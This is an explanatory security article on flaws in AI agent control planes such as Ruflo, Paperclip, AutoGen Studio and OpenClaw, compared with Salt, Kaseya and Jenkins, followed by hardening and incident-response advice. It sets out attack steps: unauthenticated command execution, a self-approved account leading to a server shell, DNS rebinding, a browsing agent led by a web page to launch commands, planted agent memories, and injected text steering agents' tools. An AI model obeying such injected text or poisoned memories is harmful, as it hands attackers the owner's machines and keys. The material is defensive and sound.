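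Ruflo, formerly Claude Flow, coordinates groups of up to 100 agents. A single service, the MCP bridge, provides its 233 tools for running shell commands, querying databases, managing agents and storing memories. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* describes CVE-2026-59726, which the security company Noma named RufRoot. In the default Docker deployment, the bridge listened on every network interface and required no login, so one HTTP request could run a command in its container.

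The attacker could then read the owner's API keys for model providers and start new groups of agents at the owner's expense. They could also plant entries in AgentDB, the store of learned patterns that influences the agents' output for every user. Synack's *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* adds that the attacker first had to be able to reach the bridge, which depended on how the owner deployed it.

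The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10 and is fixed in version 3.16.3. MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* lists CISA's exploitation rating as "none" on 9 July 2026, the day the record appeared. OffSeq (2026) later had no reports of attacks and had detected none on its own sensors. A public exploit was added to Exploit-DB 125 days after disclosure.

### An account that approved itself

Paperclip is a control plane that its developers present as a way to run "zero-human companies", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*. Its users can import a company as a bundle of files that define agents and the commands those agents run. Layani (2026), in *Breaking the Paperclip*, describes three flaws that Oasis Security found. The worst, CVE-2026-41679, scored 10 and gave a stranger a shell on the server in four steps:

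1. The attacker created an account. By default, anyone could sign up, and Paperclip did not verify email addresses.
2. They requested an API credential and approved the request themselves. This gave them board-level access, one level below the administrator of the whole installation.
3. They imported a company containing an agent set up to run a command of their choice. Only an installation administrator could create a company directly, but board-level access was enough to import one.
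4. They woke the agent, and Paperclip ran the command under the server's own account.

Step 3 worked because Paperclip offered two ways to do the same thing and applied different checks to each. The attack did not require a model to misread anything. A similar flaw in OpenClaw had earlier allowed its general command relay to rewrite a node's execution policy.

Oasis Security also found several API routes that didn't require a login or didn't check which company the caller belonged to. These routes exposed agents' work data and details of the deployment, and the flaw scored 8.3. In Paperclip's code, each route had to call its own access check, so a route was left open if a developer forgot to add the call.

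Version 2026.416.0 fixes all three flaws. Layani reports no attacks on real installations.

### Pages that reached a local control plane

Paperclip's third flaw, which scored 9.6, affected developers who ran it on their own computers. In this mode, Paperclip listened on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, and treated every request as the local administrator's. An attacker could exploit this with DNS rebinding. After the developer opens a page on the attacker's domain, the attacker changes the domain's address record to point to 127.0.0.1. The browser still treats the page and the local service as one site, so the page's script can send requests to Paperclip and read the replies. The script could import a malicious agent and wake it.

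OpenClaw's browser attacks did not need this trick, because they used WebSocket connections.

In the attack that Microsoft (2026) calls AutoJack, the visitor to the malicious page is an agent. AutoGen Studio is an interface for trying out agents built with AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft Research. Microsoft's researchers ran it on the same computer as an agent that summarises web pages, and the attack went as follows:

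1. The user gave the agent the address of the attacker's page. Injected text in something the agent had read earlier could also have sent it there.
2. The agent's browser loaded the page and ran its script, which opened a WebSocket connection to AutoGen Studio on loopback.
3. AutoGen Studio accepted the connection without a login. Its general login check skipped this path because the developers expected the code behind it to do its own check, which that code never did. Turning on a login for the rest of the program made no difference.
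4. The address of the connection contained a description of an MCP server to start, including a command line. AutoGen Studio ran the command without checking that it belonged to an MCP server.

In the test, the command opened the Windows calculator. The model only had to visit the page, as its user had asked, so training it to refuse dangerous commands would not have prevented the attack.

Microsoft's account of step 3 doesn't adequately explain how a page from an outside site would pass AutoGen Studio's check of the `Origin` header, which accepted only pages from the local machine. Microsoft argues that a page in a local agent's browser passes this check, but the header names the site that served the page, so an outside page should have failed there too. A page served from the same computer would have passed, and Microsoft describes the demonstration as a local proof of concept. An agent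 that can run code could also have passed, because a program outside a browser can put any value in the header. The missing login and the unchecked command are better supported.

The affected feature was never released on PyPI, the usual source of Python packages. Microsoft checked the published version, 0.4.2.2, and found that it lacked the vulnerable route. Only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its main branch before commit b047730 were exposed. Microsoft describes no attack apart from its own test. The fix puts the route behind the login check and makes the server store the command in advance, so the connection supplies only an identifier. OpenClaw's stored plan for approved commands works on the same principle.

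### Salt and Kaseya

Salt is a tool for configuring servers. A central master sends commands to programs called minions, which run on the other machines, normally with full administrator rights. The minions open the connections, as OpenClaw's nodes do.

In April 2020, the security company F-Secure disclosed CVE-2020-11651, a flaw in the remote administration tool Salt. Salt's central server, the master, sends commands to the machines it manages, called minions. The master mistakenly let clients call two functions without logging in. One returned the key that authenticates the master's own administrator, and the other queued commands for the minions. Anyone who could reach the master could therefore run commands on every machine it managed. Versions 2019.2.4 and 3000.2 fixed the flaw.

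F-Secure had found more than 6,000 masters on the public internet. Within days of the disclosure, attackers broke into systems belonging to the blogging platform Ghost, the Android project LineageOS and the certificate company DigiCert. Cisco later reported that attackers had compromised six of its masters. These are counts of masters or victims, and no reliable total exists for the machines those masters controlled.

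Better figures exist for Kaseya VSA, a remote administration tool used by companies that manage other businesses' computers. On 2 July 2021, the criminal group REvil bypassed the login on these providers' self-hosted VSA servers. It then used VSA to send ransomware, disguised as a software update, to the computers they managed. Kaseya estimated that the attack affected fewer than 60 direct customers and fewer than 1,500 downstream businesses. If both numbers were close to those limits, the attack reached about 25 businesses through each compromised customer. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had to close most of its roughly 800 shops because its checkout supplier relied on VSA. REvil claimed to have infected more than a million systems, but nobody independently confirmed that figure.

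Most of the victims had no relationship with Kaseya and may not have known that VSA was on their computers. The damage from a compromise can therefore spread across organisations even when someone set up every connection on purpose. An owner who pairs a client's server with their own OpenClaw gateway exposes the client in the same way.

### Machines that act on the centre

In Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, a controller assigns jobs to build machines. Jenkins calls these machines agents, though they are unrelated to AI. They often run code from people who aren't authorized to administer the controller, so a path from a build machine back to the controller would give those people much more access than intended.

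Jenkins' developers began restricting what build machines could request from the controller in 2014, but administrators could turn the restrictions off. In November 2021, the developers fixed a group of flaws that let build machines read and write files on the controller, and soon afterwards they removed the option to turn the restrictions off. Another flaw, CVE-2024-43044, fixed in August 2024, still let a build machine read any file on the controller, which could be enough to take it over. The developers published no count of affected installations.

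OpenClaw's node-to-gateway flaws in 2026 were of the same kind, and so was a flaw in Paperclip. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41208*, a Paperclip agent could edit its own configuration, including a command that the server ran when it prepared the agent's workspace. An attacker with a single agent's credential could therefore run commands on the server. Version 2026.416.0 also fixes this flaw. Jenkins needed repairs a decade after its developers had identified the danger, so OpenClaw's gateway will probably need more fixes than the two it has had.

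### The cases side by side

| Centre | Connected machines or agents | Entry | Direction of spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI gateway | Agents and their tools | Connection without a login | Centre to agents | Public demonstration, no confirmed attack |
| Ruflo MCP bridge | Up to 100 agents | HTTP request without a login | Centre to agents, keys and memory | Shell in the container, no attack on record |
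| Paperclip server | Agents that run commands on the server | Self-approved account, or a web page in local mode | Outsider to centre | Shell on the server or the developer's computer, no attack reported |
| Paperclip server, CVE-2026-41208 | Agents with their own credentials | One agent's credential | Agent to centre | Shell on the server |
| AutoGen Studio, development version | MCP servers it starts | Page opened by a browsing agent | Browsing agent to centre | Microsoft's own test; no published package affected |
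| Salt master | Servers running minions | Functions exposed without a login | Centre to machines | Confirmed attacks within days, no reliable total |
| Kaseya VSA server | Client businesses' computers | Login bypass | Centre to machines, across organisations | Ransomware at fewer than 1,500 businesses |
| Jenkins controller | Build machines | Requests from a build machine | Machine to centre | File access and possible takeover, no count |

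The most common fault is a missing check on one interface. PraisonAI, Paperclip, AutoGen Studio and Salt could all check callers, but each had at least one route into the control plane that skipped the check. The gap is hard for an owner to notice because the login page works and the settings look correct.

Eli Ainhorn, a researcher at Noma, told SC Media that Paperclip, OpenClaw, RufRoot and a flaw called GitLost show "the exact same failure", which he describes as dangerous default network permissions combined with tools that treat untrusted input as safe instructions. Ruflo did have dangerous defaults, since it opened its bridge to the network by default. Treating untrusted input as instructions describes an OpenClaw agent that obeys a web page, but not the Ruflo and Paperclip attacks, which sent ordinary requests to servers that failed to check them. Fixing those two flaws took conventional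 security work and did not require making a model harder to manipulate.

These cases cannot show how common the faults are, because researchers seldom publish reports on platforms where they found nothing. The absence of confirmed attacks on three of the agent platforms is also weak reassurance. Infosecurity Magazine mentions a flaw in Langflow, another tool for building agents, that attackers exploited within 20 hours.

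### What agents add

An attacker on PraisonAI's open gateway could write an ordinary sentence and leave an agent to find the right tool, whereas an attacker on a Salt master has to know which command to send. This lowers the skill an attack requires. More importantly, it lets more people attempt one, because an agent, unlike a Salt master, may also carry out instructions in a web page or a log file.

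Among the older tools, Jenkins is the most similar to an agent. A build machine runs instructions from a project's files, so anyone who can change those files can run commands on the machine. But the administrator knows which files contain instructions and can restrict who edits them. With an agent, any text the model reads may act as an instruction, and nobody can list all of that text in advance.

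Stored memory also makes recovery harder. Updating Ruflo to version 3.16.3 closes the bridge but doesn't remove saved data, so agents could keep using patterns that an attacker planted in AgentDB before the update. Intruders on older systems also leave extra accounts and scheduled jobs, but an administrator can list those and compare them with a record of what should exist. A planted memory is harder to find because it sits among thousands of legitimate ones and may look like ordinary advice, such as to send build results to a particular address.

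It is uncertain how much such an entry changes an agent's behaviour. A model may not retrieve a planted memory, or may ignore it, whereas a scheduled job runs every time. SecurityWeek lists poisoned output among the possible consequences of RufRoot but gives no measurement of how often the poisoning would work. Restoring AgentDB from a copy made before the break-in would remove the entry, but also everything the agents had learned since the copy was made.

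### When central administration reduces the risk

Despite these weaknesses, central management can still be safer than managing each machine separately. It lets an owner install an update on every machine at once and remove a stolen laptop with one command. People who maintain ten machines by hand tend to forget some of them, and attackers look for those machines.

A simple model shows when the benefit outweighs the added risk. Suppose an owner has n equally valuable machines, and attackers break into each with probability p a year if the owner patches them by hand, or q if the centre does it promptly. Attackers break into the centre itself with probability c and then get every machine. Leaving aside the value of the centre, the expected annual loss is np machines without it and n(1 − (1 − q)(1 − c)) with it. The centre reduces the expected loss if

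c < (p − q) / (1 − q).

If prompt patching cuts the risk to each machine from 2% to 1%, central management lowers the average loss only if the chance of a break-in at the central server stays below about 1%. This limit is the same for any number of machines. But the model ignores whether machines are lost separately or all at once, and an owner who could not survive losing every machine at once may reasonably prefer a higher average loss.

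Return edges, which let a managed machine take over the centre, remove the security advantage of central management. If any of ten machines can take over the centre, and attackers independently have a 1% chance of breaking into each, the chance of losing everything is at least 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. That makes each machine almost five times as likely to be lost as when the owner patched it by hand.

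Central management both helped and hindered the response to the Kaseya attack. On the day it began, Kaseya shut down the VSA servers it hosted and told its customers to switch off their own. The number of VSA servers on the internet fell from more than 2,200 to fewer than 140 within days, according to the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which had reported the underlying flaw in April. Warning the owners of a couple of thousand servers was far quicker than reaching every business managed through them. But switching off VSA also took away the tool that service providers would have used to repair their clients' computers, and Kaseya did not release a patch until 11 July.

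A server that an organisation relies on to patch its other machines can itself need urgent patching. Windows Server Update Services (WSUS) distributes Microsoft's updates inside an organisation, and Darktrace describes a flaw in it that could let an attacker run code without logging in. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 14 October 2025, but its first patch did not fully fix it, and another followed on 23 October. WSUS servers don't normally need to be reachable from the internet, yet thousands reportedly were.

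Revocation has a similar limit. Removing a node from an OpenClaw gateway works well when the owner has lost the node but still controls the gateway. If an attacker controls the gateway, they can pair the device again or add another, so the owner has to stop the node software on each machine.

The case for central management is therefore strongest for an organisation with many neglected servers and someone whose job is to watch the machine that manages them. It is weaker for a person who pairs two laptops with a home gateway. If the laptops already install their own updates, p and q are almost equal, and even a small chance of a break-in at the gateway adds more risk than central patching removes.

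## How to limit the damage

An owner can limit the damage from a break-in by removing connections between machines, restricting what the remaining connections allow, or making the gateway harder to enter. Removing connections does the most to reduce what an attacker can reach. Most owners should first make the gateway harder to enter because this takes little effort, but it doesn't reduce what an attacker can reach after getting in.

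### Pairing fewer machines

The surest way to protect a machine from a compromised gateway is not to pair it. For example, an owner who only wants to know whether a build finished can have the build server post the result to a chat that the agent reads. An attacker who takes over the gateway can then see the result but gets no shell on the build server. If the build server is compromised instead, the attacker has no node connection through which to start agent runs or publish tools, though they can still put hostile text in the message.

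The drawback is that the agent can report a failed build but cannot repair it. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher, told Fortune (2026) that this is the basic tension in such systems, since more access makes an agent both more interesting and more dangerous. To check the result, the owner can run `openclaw devices list` on the gateway and then try to log in to the build server over SSH from the gateway's account. The build server should not appear in the list, and the login should fail. The login test is needed because a leftover SSH key would give an attacker the same shell access.

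If agents need shell access to several machines that differ in value, OpenClaw recommends connecting the machines to separate gateways. An attacker who takes over one gateway, or manipulates its agent, then has no direct route to the other gateway's nodes. Separation does not help if the gateways share a password or an unpatched flaw. It also fails if the second gateway runs on a node of the first, because the first gateway then has a shell on that machine.

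With two gateways, the owner has to update two installations, manage two sets of credentials, and move work between them by hand. The owner can test the separation by trying, from each gateway's account, to read the other's files and log in to its machines.

### Two changes to the six-asset example

In the hypothetical installation, the gateway G has shell access to a laptop L, a build server B and a storage server S. The laptop holds a key to a production host P, and the build server holds a token for a package registry R.

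Blocking shell access to L cuts G's reach from 6 assets to 4, because the attacker can no longer reach the laptop or the production host. If the owner instead moves B to its own gateway, the first gateway reaches 4 assets (itself, L, S and P) and the new one reaches 3 (itself, B and R). Both results assume that the machines aren't connected by any other route, such as an SSH key on the storage server that gives access to the laptop.

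With the earlier assumption of an independent 2% chance a year of a break-in at each machine, now including the second gateway, the changes have these effects:

| | Original | Shell blocked on L | B on its own gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of each gateway | 6 | 4 | 4 and 3 |
| Chance of losing everything in a year | 2% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| The same, if nodes can take over their gateway | 7.8% | 2% | 0.2% |
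| Expected loss in a year | 0.218 assets | 0.179 assets | 0.238 assets |
| The same, if nodes can take over their gateway | 0.466 assets | 0.351 assets | 0.354 assets |

Splitting the gateway slightly raises the expected loss when a compromise can spread only from gateway to node, because the second gateway is one more machine to break into. However, a single break-in no longer exposes every asset. Blocking the shell on the laptop helps less if nodes can take over the gateway, because the laptop is still a node and an intruder there can still reach all six assets.

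The better choice also depends on what the assets are worth. If the production host has a weight of 10 and every other asset has a weight of 1, blocking the shell on L reduces the value within G's reach from 15 to 4, while moving B reduces it only to 13.

### Restricting what a node will do

Many nodes, such as a Mac that only shows notifications, are useful without a shell. OpenClaw's *Node command policy* describes a deny list on the gateway, `gateway.nodes.commands.deny`, which overrides any setting that would allow a command. Adding `system.run` to this list prevents attackers from using injected text or stolen operator credentials to send shell commands to any node on that gateway. An attacker who can edit the gateway's configuration can still delete the entry.

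To restrict a single machine, the owner can start its node software with `--commands` and a list of the commands it may offer. OpenClaw stores this list on the node machine. The option also turns off the node's published tools and skills, MCP servers and desktop control, which removes some of the ways a hostile node could influence the agent. But the machine remains connected as a node, so it could still exploit a flaw in how the gateway handles events.

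Blocking only `system.run` may leave other ways to run a program. A desktop node can also offer `computer.act`, which lets an agent control the screen and could let it open a terminal. The drawback of a strict command list is that the agent can no longer build software or manage files on that machine. `openclaw nodes describe` shows which commands remain. If the restriction works, a request to run even a harmless program on the node should fail.

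When a node does need a shell, the owner can run the node software under an account with no administrator rights and no valuable credentials. In the example, if only the owner's everyday login can read the production key on L and the node runs under another account, an attacker on G gets a shell on L but does not reach P. A virtual machine gives stronger separation because the attacker would also have to break out of it to reach the owner's files. Neither protects projects and keys that the owner puts inside the account or virtual machine.

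The owner has to copy projects into that environment and give it its own limited credentials, which is inconvenient. On a Mac, the menu bar app already acts as a node under the owner's login, and according to OpenClaw's *Node*, starting a headless node beside it creates a second node identity. If the owner leaves the first one paired, the agent can still run commands with the owner's permissions. The owner can check whether the restricted account has access to their files by logging in to it and trying to read their main account's SSH folder.

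Limiting outgoing connections makes a shell less useful to an attacker. It would have stopped the IBM researchers from connecting their shell to an outside server, and it can keep an intruder on one node from reaching other machines on the network. But a node must connect to its gateway, and it returns the output of each command over that connection, so an attacker who controls the gateway can still read the node's files. They may also be able to send data to a permitted service, such as a code-hosting site.

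The owner has to allow outgoing traffic to each package registry, repository and update server that the node needs. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, blocks all outgoing traffic that its policy does not permit. NVIDIA warns that a badly configured policy may block legitimate traffic and tells users to check the logs for the cause. The rules belong on a firewall that the node's account cannot change. To test them, the owner can request an unlisted website from that account and confirm that the request fails while the node stays connected.

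Exec approvals on the node block injected commands that are not on its allowlist, but an attacker with enough authority on the gateway can edit the list. Owners can add programs to the allowlist of one machine at a time with `openclaw approvals allowlist add --node`, which OpenClaw runs from the gateway.

Approvals take up the owner's time and can delay overnight work. They also depend on the code that compares commands with the list. When wrapper programs could bypass saved approvals, the OSV advisory recommended that owners who had not yet updated require confirmation for every command or block all commands. An owner can test the policy by asking the agent to run a harmless program that is not on the list.

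### Protecting the gateway and its agents

Keeping the gateway on loopback, behind an SSH tunnel or a private network, stops strangers from connecting to it and makes a stolen token harder to use. Positive Technologies recommends this in its entry on the HTTP tool flaw. This setup would not have stopped the attacks through the owner's browser, and it does not protect against injected text or an intruder on a node that already has a tunnel.

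Loopback also doesn't remove any edges from the graph. If it lowers the chance of a break-in at G from 2% to 1%, the chance of losing all six assets also falls from 2% to 1%. But if nodes can take over the gateway, the chance of losing all six falls only from 7.8% to 6.8%, because the attacker can still enter through any of the other three machines.

Each remote device then needs a tunnel or a private-network client. The owner can check the setup by trying to connect to the gateway's public address and port from a phone on mobile data, with the private-network client turned off.

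In July 2021, after the Kaseya attack, CISA and the FBI gave service providers similar advice, which predates self-hosted agents. They told providers to restrict their remote management tools to known pairs of network addresses, or to put the administrative interfaces behind a VPN or a firewall on a dedicated network.

Narrow operator scopes limit what a thief can do with one script's credential. A monitoring script that only needs `operator.read` should not have the gateway's shared password. A thief can still do whatever the credential's scope allows, and `operator.write` gives access to a shell through the agent. The owner has to manage a separate credential for each script, and a script may stop working if it lacks a permission it needs. The owner can test the limit by trying to approve a device with the script's credential.

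Agents that read web pages or strangers' emails should not be able to administer the gateway or direct other agents. For such agents, OpenClaw recommends denying these four tools:

- `gateway`, which reads the configuration and installs updates
- `cron`, which creates scheduled jobs
- `sessions_spawn`, which starts other agent sessions
- `sessions_send`, which sends messages to them

Denying these four tools stops injected text from using them to leave a scheduled job behind or pass instructions to an agent with more access. But the list does not include `exec`, so an agent with only these four denied can still run shell commands on a node. An owner who wants to prevent that has to deny `exec` and `nodes` as well, as OpenClaw does in its sample configuration for a public agent. That sample allows `sessions_send` and `sessions_spawn`, even though the general advice is to deny both. It limits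 the agent to its own session and those it starts, but an owner who copies it should still remove the two tools unless the agent needs them.

The restricted agent can no longer schedule a reminder or hand work to another agent, so the owner has to do both. `openclaw sandbox explain` prints the restrictions in force, and the owner can test them by asking the agent to create a scheduled job.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advised developers to keep privileged tools away from a model that processes outsiders' text. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a related restriction in *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated tasks and attacks. The model chose the tools it needed for the user's task before it read any outside data, and the researchers withheld the rest. With GPT-4o, this reduced the share of successful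 injections from more than half to less than a tenth. The defence cannot help when the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. The tests used a 2024 model and did not involve OpenClaw or its nodes, so the figures do not predict how well OpenClaw's tool restrictions work.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 leaves to the owner

OpenClaw 2.0 improved several controls but kept the permissive defaults for a single trusted owner. Sandboxing is still off by default, according to TechSpot. The release is numbered 2026.8.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026).

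| Setting | Default | How to restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's tools on the gateway machine | No sandbox | Turn on the sandbox for each agent that reads outside text |
| Shell commands on an approved node | Run without a prompt | Set an allowlist or require approval |
| Enrolment after an SSH key check | On | Set `gateway.nodes.pairing.sshVerify` to `false` |
| Enrolment by network range | Off | Leave it off |
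| Agent sessions hosted on a node, if enabled | Run directly on the machine | Set container isolation on the node |

According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for version 2.0, removing a device now also ends any worker access it had. Owners can approve a recurring job's command once and withdraw that approval later, so a strict policy is more practical for overnight work.

Version 2.0 also added a secret store that can insert a password or key into an approved web request without showing it to the model. This protects commands that run on the gateway, but not those on remote nodes. The store does not encrypt its contents on disk, so an attacker who can read the gateway's state folder can steal them.

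Owners can run `openclaw security audit` to check for weak settings. Each finding has a fixed identifier, so a script can run the audit regularly and raise an alarm when a particular problem appears.

### What to do after a suspected breach

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* covers stopping the gateway, closing outside access, changing credentials and reviewing logs, conversations and settings. It leaves out removing nodes, checking scheduled jobs and memory, and rebuilding machines. For an installation with nodes, a fuller response would go in this order:

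1. Isolate the machines. The owner takes the gateway off the network and stops the node software on each paired machine directly, since an attacker may control any command sent through the gateway. They should copy the gateway's logs before restarting anything. OpenClaw stores these in `/tmp` by default, a folder that many systems clear at startup.
2. Revoke the devices. With the gateway reachable only from its own machine, the owner turns off automatic enrolment, which could let a removed machine rejoin, and then removes the nodes and any operator devices they no longer trust. An attacker who had a shell on the gateway could have altered its records, so removal is only a temporary measure until the gateway has been rebuilt.
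3. Rotate the credentials on the gateway and every node. From a clean computer, the owner cancels the old keys with the services that issued them. In the example, this includes the laptop's production key and the build server's registry token, even if the attacker entered through G. Node services installed with `--auth-from-env` have a saved copy of the gateway's shared credential, according to OpenClaw, so the owner has to replace it there too. New secrets should go onto a machine only after it is clean, or the attacker may copy them as well.
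4. Inspect scheduled jobs and memory. The owner should also check plugins, skills, lasting approvals and each node's execution policy. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, warn that planted memories can influence an agent long after the original source has gone, as the entries planted through Ruflo could. A copy of the memory from before the breach makes unexpected additions easier to find.
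5. Rebuild. The owner reinstalls the gateway machine and every node on which the attacker may have run commands, restores only files they have reviewed, and pairs the nodes with new keys. `openclaw security audit --deep` can then check the new settings, but a clean result does not show that a machine is free of malware.

Updating OpenClaw closes the flaw that let the attacker in, but it does not cancel stolen keys, delete scheduled jobs or remove planted memories. Some protections in version 2.0 also apply only to new items. Existing sessions without a permission mode keep their earlier permissions, and plugins already enabled keep their access.

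The gateway and its nodes also update separately. Packaged headless nodes check for a new version every hour but install it only when idle, so a busy build server can postpone an update indefinitely. Mac and phone apps that act as nodes do not use this updater. An owner could therefore update the gateway and still have a node with a known flaw in its own command filter.

### How the design could limit the damage

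Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a single policy check that covers every route to a sensitive action. OpenClaw has already taken some steps toward this. Version 2026.3.31 removed `nodes.run`, a second way of sending shell commands to nodes. A plugin that adds its own node commands can now also set a policy that applies whether the request comes from the agent, the command line or the general relay.

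A single check is easier to review, although a mistake in it affects every route at once. The check also needs a record of where each request came from. Without one, a valid operator's request to run a program looks the same whether the operator or instructions injected into a web page prompted it. If the check runs on the gateway, an attacker who controls the gateway can bypass it.

Enforcement on the node addresses that last problem. A node that hosts complete agent sessions can run each one in its own container, and according to OpenClaw, the gateway cannot silently turn this off. If the container engine fails, the node refuses the session, which then runs on the gateway by default. To prevent that, owners have to require a particular device in the gateway's settings.

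The container protects most of the node's files, but the agent can still modify its assigned workspace and open ordinary outgoing connections. Windows nodes do not support this option. The container also covers only hosted sessions, so the gateway can still run commands outside it if the owner leaves `system.run` available.

OpenClaw's developers describe another local setting, which limits hosted sessions to chosen folders, as a guardrail and not a boundary against a compromised gateway. The gateway may still be able to reach other folders through the shell. Restrictions enforced on the node work only if they cover every available command and the gateway cannot change them. OpenClaw's exec approvals fail the second condition because administrators can edit them remotely. A setting that allowed changes only from the node machine would make the approvals much stronger, but administrators would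 have to visit or log in to each machine separately to change them.

OpenClaw also verifies the software that nodes use to host sessions. The gateway sends the node an archive containing the worker program and all its JavaScript dependencies. The node compares the archive's hash with the expected value at download and before each reuse, which protects against a damaged download or a modified copy on disk. It does not install other packages or run their installation scripts, which protects against a malicious package entering during installation.

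Hash verification gives much less protection against a compromised gateway. If the gateway supplies both the archive and the expected hash, an attacker who controls it can send malicious software with a matching hash. A signature made with a key kept off the gateway would close this gap, provided the node also refused older signed versions with known flaws. Genuine worker software would still carry out harmful instructions from a manipulated model, so the owner would also need to restrict the worker's account and network access.

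*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that developers should treat injection, excessive permissions, malicious extensions and weak deployment as interacting problems, and should build boundaries that hold even when the agent follows malicious instructions. It presents its framework as a research agenda and does not claim to have tested it. A useful test would give attackers control of a node, the gateway and the agent's input in turn, and count how many other assets they could reach with each measure on and off. It should also record how many of the owner's ordinary tasks failed, since an owner who cannot get work done will probably turn the restrictions off.
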